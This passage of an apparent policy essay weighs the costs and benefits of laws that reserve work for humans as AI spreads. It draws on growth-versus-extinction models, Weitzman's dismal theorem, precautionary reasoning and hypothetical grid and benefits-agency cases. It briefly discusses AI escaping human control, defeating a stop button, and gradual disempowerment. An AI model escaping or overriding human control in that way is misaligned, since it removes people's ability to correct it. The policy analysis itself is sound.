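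These numbers don't measure the harm done by a particular mandate, because the paper is about when to launch superintelligence. The Illinois therapy law does not postpone a cure for aging, and a country could require human judges while AI did all its medical research. The paper's most relevant remark is that laws making it harder to lay off workers would probably slow AI progress a little. A critic who blames a mandate for some of the 62 million deaths a year must first estimate how long it would delay superintelligence. Most mandates would probably cause almost no delay. A rule that people must approve each step of AI research might be an exception, but it could also make the launch safer.

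### How much risk is growth worth?

AI might speed up economic growth as well as lengthen lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth, and finds that the answer depends mainly on how much they gain from becoming richer.

Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. With logarithmic (log) utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. A number called γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. It is 1 for log utility, and a higher γ also means that people are more averse to risk.

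In the first of two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should go on using it until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

The right side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. The left side is about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and people consume about $40,000 a year. The left side rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose, and the curvature determines how fast. With log utility, it reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times higher, which takes 40 years of AI and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the right side is 5, which is already below the left side, so society should stop at once even with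 log utility.

The second model has a single gamble at the start. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, it grows by 10% a year, and mortality may also fall by half. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 (log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
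| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In later slides, Jones summarizes the findings as 33% with log utility and 2% or less with more risk aversion, rising to about 25% if AI halves mortality. The paper supports the 2% figure only for a γ of 3.

The cutoff falls so sharply because well-being has a ceiling once γ is above 1. At a γ of 2, if well-being today is 6, no amount of consumption can raise it above 7, a gain of one sixth. Ordinary growth would provide part of that gain anyway, so the most people should risk for infinite wealth is about 7%.

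Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Jones says extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of being alive. Longer life alone accounts for most of the 25%. With a discount rate of 1% and a mortality rate of 1%, a person's future is worth 1 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of life at today's value. If mortality falls to 0.5%, it is worth about 67 years. Risking 50 years to get 67 is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below 25%, even if nobody gets richer.

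Jones uses illustrative growth rates and risks, and does not try to settle whether to shut AI down. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. It also leaves out safety research, although Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered.

The paper does not discuss mandates, but its reasoning suggests a way to sort the losses they cause. If a mandate makes services more expensive for people who are already well off, the loss in well-being may be small compared with the money involved. If it leads to deaths that AI would have prevented, extra wealth does not make that loss less serious. Cheaper services matter more to the poor, who, as Jones observes, have more to gain from higher consumption.

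### Option value on the other side

A legislature can wait before delegating to AI or before regulating, and the economic theory of waiting does not determine which decision to postpone.

Rinehart (2025) argues for the second kind of patience in *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Investors call the right to make an investment later a real option, and Rinehart thinks regulators hold something similar. By waiting, they can respond to harms that have actually appeared rather than risk writing rules for the wrong problem. Rinehart adds that AI would still be governed while they wait, by courts, consumer protection agencies and more than 500 existing federal regulations, standards and other documents.

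The argument for delaying mandates works if a legislature can regulate just as effectively later, but this is disputed for mandates that reserve roles for humans. A parliament that bans automated benefit decisions ten years from now may find that no people are left who can decide claims. It would still have the legal power to pass the mandate, but the mandate would achieve very little.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) agree that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now, because regulators are bad at predicting technology and rules tend to last. But they think the option to regulate later is worth little to a government that doesn't know how to use it, and that building the expertise takes years. They want governments to hire experts, test advanced models, require reports from developers and protect whistleblowers, so that they could regulate competently if they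 had to.

Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on this. They argue that if AI may change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a measure with a 5% chance of helping is worth funding. Their proposals include a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts who could advise the US government in an emergency. The same reasoning could justify paying officials to keep practicing work that AI has taken over, though Winter and Bullock do not discuss this. They are much less willing to accept harm to innovation, so their approach is harder to reconcile with a mandate that stops firms from using AI.

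They consider the objection that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Their answer is oversight by elected politicians, and they avoid recommending broader emergency powers. They also point out that a rule against regulation can remove options. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so such a ban would have been hard to undo.

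Other writers fear that restrictions on AI development would be the irreversible step. A forum post by wolajacy (2026), *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart after a pause. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, gives a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date will delay advanced AI by more than ten years. In Bostrom's account of how this could happen, people might decide on each planned launch date to wait a little longer, and those in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer a delay. He is less worried about a pause by a leading developer, because it would end when rivals caught up.

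These are conjectures about a halt to AI development, and investors have returned to AI after earlier slumps. A mandate for one profession would be much easier to reverse than a worldwide ban. Still, many laws stay in force after the reasons for them are gone, and a mandate without an end date could too.

Barnett has also objected more generally to arguments from option value. Every action is irreversible in some sense, and large changes are usually harder to reverse than small ones, so the argument seems to recommend delaying all large changes and would have counted against the Industrial Revolution. One answer is that people know only in hindsight how well industrialization turned out, so caution might have been reasonable at the time.

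The formula for quasi-option value gives a better answer, because it makes waiting valuable only if people will learn something that could change their decision. Few people in 1780 could have learned in another twenty years what steam power would do to the climate or to wages. Barnett's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats irreversibility alone as a reason to wait, but not against a defender of a mandate who can say what people will learn and by when. Sunstein makes the related point that precaution would forbid every course of action if people applied it to every risk.

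### When both choices can get stuck

The two-period example can include both dangers. Human control was worth 6 in each period, and delegation had a 20% chance of turning out badly. Delegating at once was worth 12 + 7.2r, where r is the chance that the society could restore human control in time.

Now let s be the chance that lawmakers actually repeal the mandate if AI turns out to be safe. If they don't, the society gets 6 in the second period instead of 10. Assuming that people can certainly do the work under the mandate, it is worth

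6 + 0.8 × [10s + 6(1 − s)] + 0.2 × 6 = 12 + 3.2s.

The mandate is the better choice only if s, the chance of repealing it when the news is good, is more than 2.25 times r, the chance of undoing a bad delegation. If s is 90%, r must be below 40%, and if s is 50%, r must be below about 22%. A mandate that is hard to repeal can therefore still be the better choice, but only if delegation is much harder to reverse.

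Lawmakers can raise both s and r. An end date on the mandate raises s, because the protected profession then has to win a new vote to keep the mandate. A reserve of practiced staff raises r, and an end date on the delegation can too.

### Two mandates compared

A fair comparison covers the same four points for each choice: what people would lose for good, how likely that loss is, what they would learn, and whether they could switch to the other choice later. The answers can differ greatly between mandates, as two hypothetical cases show.

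The first is the rule that officials must decide every claim at the imaginary benefits agency. Few lives depend on it. Keeping the rule gives up $30 million a year. This loss is nearly certain, but most of it is money. However, a family that loses its home over a wrongly refused claim may never get it back. The agency learns little about the software unless it also runs the software on the same claims. It can delegate decisions later if lawmakers allow that.

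If the agency delegates now, its officials will get out of practice. By the earlier estimate, taking the work back would lead to two years of extra errors and cost $60 million in total. The agency would also learn how the software handles real claims, and it could take the work back if it had kept enough officials to teach the others.

Neither choice does much permanent damage, so the agency can decide by comparing ordinary costs. Two more years of the full mandate would cost $60 million, the same as delegating, having the system fail, and retraining. The delay would be worth that much only if failure were almost certain, or if a faulty system would do great harm before the agency stopped it. Having officials decide a tenth of the claims would be cheaper and would let the agency compare their decisions with the software's. The argument about gradual disempowerment could still support a broader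 mandate.

The second mandate is a national rule that a doctor must read every emergency scan before treatment begins. Suppose there is a 90% chance that software working alone is sound and would save 1,000 more lives a year than doctors do. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw and would lead to 3,000 more deaths a year until doctors took over again. Two years of testing under the mandate would show whether the software has the flaw.

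People will die whichever choice the country makes, and those deaths can't be reversed. If the country waits, there is a 0.9 chance that the software is sound and that 2,000 people die who could have lived, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800 lives. If it delegates at once, there is a 0.1 chance that the software is flawed and causes 3,000 deaths a year until doctors discover the flaw and take over. If that takes T years, the expected loss is 0.1 × 3,000 × T = 300T lives. Waiting is better only if T is more than six years.

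If hospitals let their doctors lose the skill and T is ten years, the country loses 3,000 lives on average by delegating at once, and it should wait. If hospitals keep enough doctors in practice to take over within two years, it loses 600 by delegating at once and would lose three times as many by waiting. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a reserve of skilled people can be a reason to drop a stricter mandate sooner. If the testing would reveal nothing, the country would lose lives by waiting and then face the same gamble.

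The reserve shortens T only if someone notices the flaw. For that, some of the doctors would have to read scans without seeing the software's answers, and the hospital would have to compare their readings with those answers.

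## Do these arguments justify any cost?

A critic can use the defenders' own claims about permanent loss to argue against them. If losing control over its own affairs would harm a society forever, and no sum of money could make up for it, then that loss is worse than any finite sacrifice. Every delegation to AI makes the loss at least slightly more likely, so a mandate for human control that lowers the risk by one in a billion is worth having whatever people give up for it, including the lives of those who die because of the delay. By the same logic, a country should ban pocket calculators, because people who no longer do arithmetic by hand are slightly worse at checking machines. The critic concludes that an argument with these implications must contain a mistake.

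This version of the rejoinder is a reconstruction. Barnett comes close to it in objecting that option value arguments would have counted against the Industrial Revolution, but that objection was aimed at the appeal to irreversibility, not at the claim that control is worth any sacrifice.

Calling the loss infinite also helps defenders less than it seems to. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite, so a mandate that lowers the risk by ten percentage points looks no better than one that lowers it by one in a billion. A mandate might also lead to a permanent loss itself, for example by leaving a country too weak to resist a rival that used AI freely. Then the expected loss is infinite with or without the mandate, and we cannot use expected value to choose between them.

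### How an expected loss can grow without limit

Ordinary expected-value reasoning can produce a similar result even if no loss is treated as infinitely bad. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem, which concerns how much a society should give up now to guarantee itself slightly more in a future that might be disastrous.

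The theorem starts from the fact that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. Weitzman, like Jones, measures this effect with γ. If γ is 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. The dollar's value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

How much such disasters matter depends on how likely they are. If the possible outcomes followed a bell curve and economists knew their exact spread, the probability of a disaster would fall so fast with its severity that extreme disasters would hardly affect the total. But economists have to estimate the spread from limited observations, and it might be much wider than they think. Once they allow for this, the curve looks almost the same in the middle but has a "fat" tail, where the probability falls much more slowly.

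The value of a dollar then rises faster than the probability falls. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a tenfold fall in consumption is 1 in 1,000, of a hundredfold fall 1 in 16,000, and of a thousandfold fall 1 in 81,000. Multiplying each chance by the value of a dollar in that disaster gives 0.1, 0.6 and 12. Each rarer disaster adds more than the one before, so the total has no limit. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough to limit the total.

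Taken literally, the theorem implies that a society should give up almost everything for a little more security. Weitzman avoids this by assuming that consumption cannot fall below a level at which civilization ends. That level depends on a number, λ, which measures how much people would pay to lower the risk of reaching it. A λ of 100 means that they would give up about 1% of their consumption to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk. Weitzman considers 100 roughly right for an individual's own death and thinks the figure for civilization could be much higher. If γ is 2, his assumptions imply that the largest share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of catastrophe is

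qλ / (1 + qλ).

| λ | To remove a 0.5% risk | To remove a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.98% | 50% |

The 83% is Weitzman's own example. A tiny risk justifies only a tiny premium unless λ is enormous, and a society should pay any price to remove any risk only in the limit where λ is infinite. But the cap doesn't resolve Weitzman's worry, because nobody knows what λ is for a whole civilization. The answer is finite but depends mostly on a guess about λ.

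Weitzman asked whether his theorem would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and said he did not have the full answer. He listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so catastrophes that might compare with climate change, though climate change worried him most. His test was how much people already know about a danger. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to say that a huge impact is very unlikely. There is no comparable record of societies losing control to AI, so by this test the danger is harder to dismiss than an asteroid. The lack of a record is as good a reason for studying the probability as for making sacrifices to reduce it.

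### Why the result depends on its assumptions

The economist William Nordhaus objected that no real society has the preferences the theorem requires. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) gives the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, they should spend the money however small the chance of impact, even if it is far below one in a trillion. Actual societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would ruin them.

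Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail alone does not make the expected value of a future dollar infinite. In a simplified version of the theorem, the value is infinite only if γ is at least one greater than a number that measures how quickly the tail thins out. To estimate that number, Nordhaus collected data on falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimate was about 4.2 for all the disasters in the sample and about 2.4 for the very worst. If the number is roughly 3, γ would have to be at least 4, which Nordhaus considered higher than economists normally observe.

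The margin is smaller than this suggests. Other economists put γ between 1.5 and 4, and the estimate for the worst disasters would lower the threshold to about 3.4. The data also come from single countries, which could trade with and borrow from the rest of the world while they recovered. The data are therefore weak evidence about a permanent loss that affects every country.

For judging mandates, Nordhaus's most useful point is that the theorem does not imply any particular policy. The best policy can be quite modest even when the expected loss is infinite, because outcomes that no policy can prevent are the same whatever people choose, so they don't affect which policy is best. If an AI system powerful enough to escape human control would also defeat any official with a stop button, that outcome may justify other precautions but does not justify the button.

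Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the probabilities may have fat tails but denies that an extra dollar could be infinitely valuable. The limit might be the value of a human life, or many times that if future generations would die too. If the value of an extra dollar is limited, the shape of the tail no longer determines by itself how much to spend.

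Pindyck compares two distributions for global warming, both with about a 10% chance that temperatures rise by more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 0.7% in the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1% in the fat-tailed one. Yet the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending if the value of an extra dollar stops rising at any point up to nearly 10°C of warming, when people in the model have lost about 90% of their consumption. This is because the thin-tailed distribution makes moderately severe warming more likely, and those outcomes count for more when the value of an extra dollar is capped.

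Neither economist concludes that societies should ignore extreme risks. Pindyck thinks people should act quickly, without waiting for economists to agree about tails, if a danger is nearly existential, not wildly improbable, and within their power to reduce. His argument rules out an infinite premium, but a large finite one may still be right.

### Limits on the option and insurance arguments

The option argument justifies costs only up to a definite limit. In the two-period example, where delegation had a 20% chance of turning out badly, a society could give up as much as 7.2 to wait and learn. With the other figures unchanged, the limit is 36 times the probability of harm, because in the bad case waiting yields 6 instead of a loss of 30. If the probability is 1%, the society should give up at most 0.36, less than a tenth of the mandate's actual cost of 4.

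If the chance of harm is one in a million, the loss would have to be about 4 million, instead of 30, to justify that cost of 4. That is 400,000 times what AI yields in a good period. A defender might believe that permanent disempowerment would be that large a loss, but the chance to learn doesn't support that belief.

People cannot pay more for insurance than they have, and they should not pay more than the reduction in risk is worth. The rejoinder is persuasive partly because it infers the value of a particular mandate from the total risk of AI. Suppose that the chance of everyone dying is 5% and that a mandate lowers it to 4.999%. If each life is valued at $10 million, as Jones did in the calculations behind those very large budgets, removing the entire risk would be worth $500,000 per person, more than many people own, while the mandate would be worth a one-time payment of $100 per person.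 A defender who claims a larger reduction still has to say which route to catastrophe the mandate blocks.

### Does agency come before everything else?

The rejoinder applies most to the argument from collective agency, but the lack of an exact price does not make agency worth more than everything else. The argument justifies any cost only if agency has absolute priority, meaning no amount of other goods can make up for even the smallest loss of it.

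A serious argument for accepting any cost is that people use their collective agency to correct all their other mistakes, so losing it puts everything else they value at risk. In 1971, John Rawls gave the basic liberties priority over economic gains, though only in societies prosperous enough to make those liberties effective. But if agency matters because it protects the other things people value, its value depends on theirs, and it is odd to sacrifice all of them to protect them slightly better.

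Giving self-government absolute priority is also hard in practice. Almost every public decision affects self-government a little, so other goods would matter only when the options were equally good for self-government. A country could not build a hospital if spending the money on its elections would make them slightly more secure. It also could not ignore deaths caused by a mandate, since people who die lose their share in governing too.

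A more moderate view is that only a minimum level of human agency needs special protection. Lawmakers might decide that voters must always be able to replace those in charge, that courts must be able to overturn an AI system's decisions, and that enough people must be able to keep essential services running. These requirements would come before ordinary benefits, but further gains in agency would be weighed against health and income. No policy can guarantee this minimum, so lawmakers would also have to decide how much risk of falling below it is acceptable.

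Alternatively, agency could have a heavy but finite weight at every level. Two hypothetical mandates illustrate the difference. Each costs $500 per person per year for twenty years, or $10,000 per person without discounting. One lowers the chance of permanent disempowerment from 2% to 1%, and the other lowers it from 0.05% to 0.0499%.

| View of agency | From 2% to 1% | From 0.05% to 0.0499% |
|---|---|---|
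| Absolute priority | Accept | Accept |
| Protected minimum, with an acceptable risk of 0.1% | Accept | Reject |
| Finite weight of $2 million per person | Accept: worth $20,000 | Reject: worth $2 |

Only absolute priority leads people to pay $10,000 each to remove a one-in-a-million risk. A protected minimum is probably easiest to write into law, but it treats a risk of 0.11% very differently from one of 0.09%. It also sets no limit on cost while the risk is too high, so a legislature that adopts it should decide in advance what to do if protecting the minimum becomes ruinously expensive. Finite weight avoids both problems but requires someone to defend a figure such as $2 million, for which there is very little evidence.

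### Several catastrophes and one income

A large premium may be too much for a society that faces other dangers, even if the case for it is well supported. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which people would pay 10% of GDP to prevent if it were the only one. Paying that much for all twelve would take 120% of GDP, which is impossible.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that preventing two catastrophes can be worth less than the sum of what preventing each is worth, even when people could pay the full sum. In its simplest example, two catastrophes will each cut future consumption in half unless people prevent them. People give the present and the future equal weight, and γ is 2. If the second catastrophe will still happen, preventing the first is worth 40% of consumption. Preventing both is worth 60%, not 80%, because people who have already given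 up a large part of their income feel each further sacrifice more.

Suppose now that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But once people have prevented one catastrophe, preventing the other is worth only 33% of their remaining consumption, less than the 35% it costs, so they should prevent only one.

A danger can matter more when there are others. If there were only one potential catastrophe, preventing it would be worth 33% of consumption. The prospect of a second raises this to 40%, because people expect to be poorer and another loss would hurt them more. Other risks therefore strengthen the case for preventing some catastrophes, but make it less likely that society should prevent them all.

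A government also cannot just start with the best project and work down the list. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, preventing the largest of three catastrophes is the best choice if people can prevent only one, but if they can prevent more, it is best to prevent only the two smaller ones.

Martin and Pindyck also made rough estimates for seven real dangers: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With a γ of 2, the amounts worth paying to prevent each one add up to about 46% of consumption, but preventing all seven is worth only 34%. The best policy is to prevent all but climate change and earthquakes. With a γ of 4, the best policy includes preventing climate change but leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They describe the estimates as speculative, and AI is not among the seven. Anyone who adds AI, at a cost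 of several percent of GDP, has to consider which of the others it might displace.

The interdependence matters little for a single small mandate. The benefits agency's $30 million a year is too small to affect the value of money in a large country, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits is enough. The interdependence does matter for very large safety budgets and for laws that together reserve much of the economy for human workers. It can also strengthen the case for a mandate. Martin and Pindyck treat a measure that prevents more than one catastrophe as a single project, and people who can run a power grid without AI would also be useful after a cyberattack or a solar storm.

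### Precautions that could cause harm

A precaution against one catastrophe could cause another. Sunstein made this objection in 2005 to strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious dangers without waiting for scientific certainty, which is common in environmental treaties. If a government must prevent anything that might do serious harm, it may neither act nor refrain from acting when both carry that risk. Suppose that software screens orders for dangerous genetic material better than people do. A strong precautionary principle would forbid using the software, because it might fail, and forbid keeping human screeners, because they might miss an order that starts a pandemic.

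But Sunstein later defended paying for some precautions, both to keep options open and to gain a margin of safety against catastrophes, even unlikely ones. In both cases, he wanted regulators to consider what the precaution would cost and which new risks it would create.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes the problem as a dilemma. A weak principle says only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, which seems too obvious to be useful, while a strong one contradicts itself. Steel argues that ignoring risks below some minimum level of evidence is not enough to solve this, because the evidence that a precaution would cause harm may meet that minimum too.

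Steel argues that a precaution should be proportionate, which involves two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also prohibit it. If a one-in-a-million chance of software failure is enough to require human screeners, then the same chance that human screeners let a pandemic through is enough to prohibit them. A defender of human screening has to raise the threshold, perhaps to one in a thousand, until it rules out the software but not the screeners. If no threshold does this, the principle supports neither. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

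This is why the arguments don't justify banning calculators. The evidence that calculators could lead to a loss of human control is very weak. Any standard of evidence low enough to justify banning them would also justify prohibiting the ban, because the ban might just as easily leave engineers unable to prevent a disaster.

### When to plan for the worst case

Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that a restricted form of this rule is the core of precaution. In Steel's summary, the restricted rule applies when four conditions hold: nothing is known about the probabilities of the outcomes, the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe, taking it means giving up very little, and any alternative might end in catastrophe.

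Few mandates for human roles meet all four conditions. With benefits claims, an agency can measure how often its software is wrong, and no plausible error in a single office would be a catastrophe for society. Gradual disempowerment comes closer, since nobody has reliable probabilities for it and the outcome could be catastrophic. But a mandate broad enough to prevent it would be expensive, and its supporters cannot promise that it would work. A rule that engineers must be able to disconnect an AI system from the power grid might cost very little, but it would not guarantee protection either.

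Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Almost any sensible rule would recommend a nearly free precaution that is certain to prevent a catastrophe, so agreement in that case does not show that people should follow maximin when the precaution is expensive or unreliable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, arguing that several precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

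Gardiner also limits the rule to realistic outcomes. The philosopher Hopster similarly holds that a doom scenario must reach a minimum level of plausibility to justify precautions. The two-period example shows why worst-case reasoning needs such a limit. If a society considered only the worst outcome, its break-even cost would be 36, because delegation could leave it with a total of −20, while waiting would leave it with at least 16 minus whatever it gave up in the first period. That figure is finite, but it stays the same whether the chance of harm is 20% or one in a billion.

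People can also give the worst case extra weight without ignoring other outcomes, an approach that *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) tries to justify. For example, if the society gives a tenth of the weight to the worst outcome and the rest to the average, the break-even cost at a 20% chance of harm rises from 7.2 to about 10.1. At a one-in-a-billion chance, it would still be 3.6, nearly enough to justify the mandate, so even this milder rule has to exclude fanciful scenarios.

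### What a defender has to state

A defender can avoid this objection by making claims that could turn out to be false. The defender has to name the loss, because a vague fear of losing control can't be weighed against the cost. The defender also has to say how much of the risk this mandate would remove and how, since the total danger from AI doesn't show how much any one rule is worth. If the case for waiting depends on learning, the defender should say what people will learn and by when. The defender has to set a maximum acceptable cost before anyone knows what the mandate's actual cost will be, and explain why a less costly measure, such as regular practice and drills for a small reserve of staff, would not be enough.

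Someone who cannot estimate the probability of a failure can instead calculate how likely it would have to be for the mandate to break even. Others can then judge whether that probability is believable.

Consider a hypothetical law for a country whose power grid AI has taken over. It requires grid companies to employ enough operators to run the grid without AI, and to test them in regular drills. This costs $200 million a year, and the law expires after five years. A grid failure would do $500 billion of damage if nobody could take over and $100 billion if the operators succeeded. There is a 0.2% chance of such a failure each year, and operators succeed half the time. They therefore save

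0.002 × 0.5 × $400 billion = $400 million a year.

A backup AI system from another company would cost only $50 million a year. Suppose it would prevent a quarter of the failures, because the rest would affect both systems. The country should buy the backup, but the operators would still save $300 million a year in the failures it doesn't prevent. The mandate is therefore still worth its cost, which should be no more than $300 million a year.

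The mandate could also stop paying for itself later, if drills showed that operators succeed less than a third of the time or if the yearly chance of a grid failure turned out to be below about 0.13%. Lawmakers should then let it expire.

Suppose a permanent law allows only human accountants to prepare tax returns for small businesses. There are 20 million of these returns a year, and each costs $200 more when a human prepares it, so the law costs $4 billion a year. Its supporters say humanity must never lose control of its economy.

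| | Grid operators | Tax returns |
|---|---|---|
| Loss feared | A long national blackout | Loss of human control over the economy |
| Risk removed | Half of the failures the backup misses become much less damaging | None stated |
| What people will learn | How often operators succeed in drills | Nothing, as no software is on trial |
| Highest acceptable cost | $300 million a year | None stated |
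| Cheaper measure | A backup system, which prevents only a quarter of failures | Accountants prepare 2% of returns, for $80 million a year |

The tax law's cost isn't justified even if human control is extremely valuable. Suppose each of 300 million people values control at $1 million, or $300 trillion in total. The law would have to lower the chance of permanent disempowerment by about 1 in 75,000 every year to justify its cost. Its supporters have not explained how preparing tax returns by hand would do that. If they are worried about losing the skill, the cheaper measure would preserve it.

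Supporters could answer that many professions together might keep a government dependent on its citizens, even though no single profession does. This is a fair reply, and it follows from Kulveit and colleagues' account of why institutions serve people, but it means supporters have to defend the whole set of mandates at once. Fifty laws of this size would cost $200 billion a year. To justify that cost at the same value of control, they would together have to lower the yearly chance of permanent disempowerment by about 1 in 1,500. Supporters would also have to show that protecting fifty professions would do more to keep the government accountable than spending $200 billion a year on something else.
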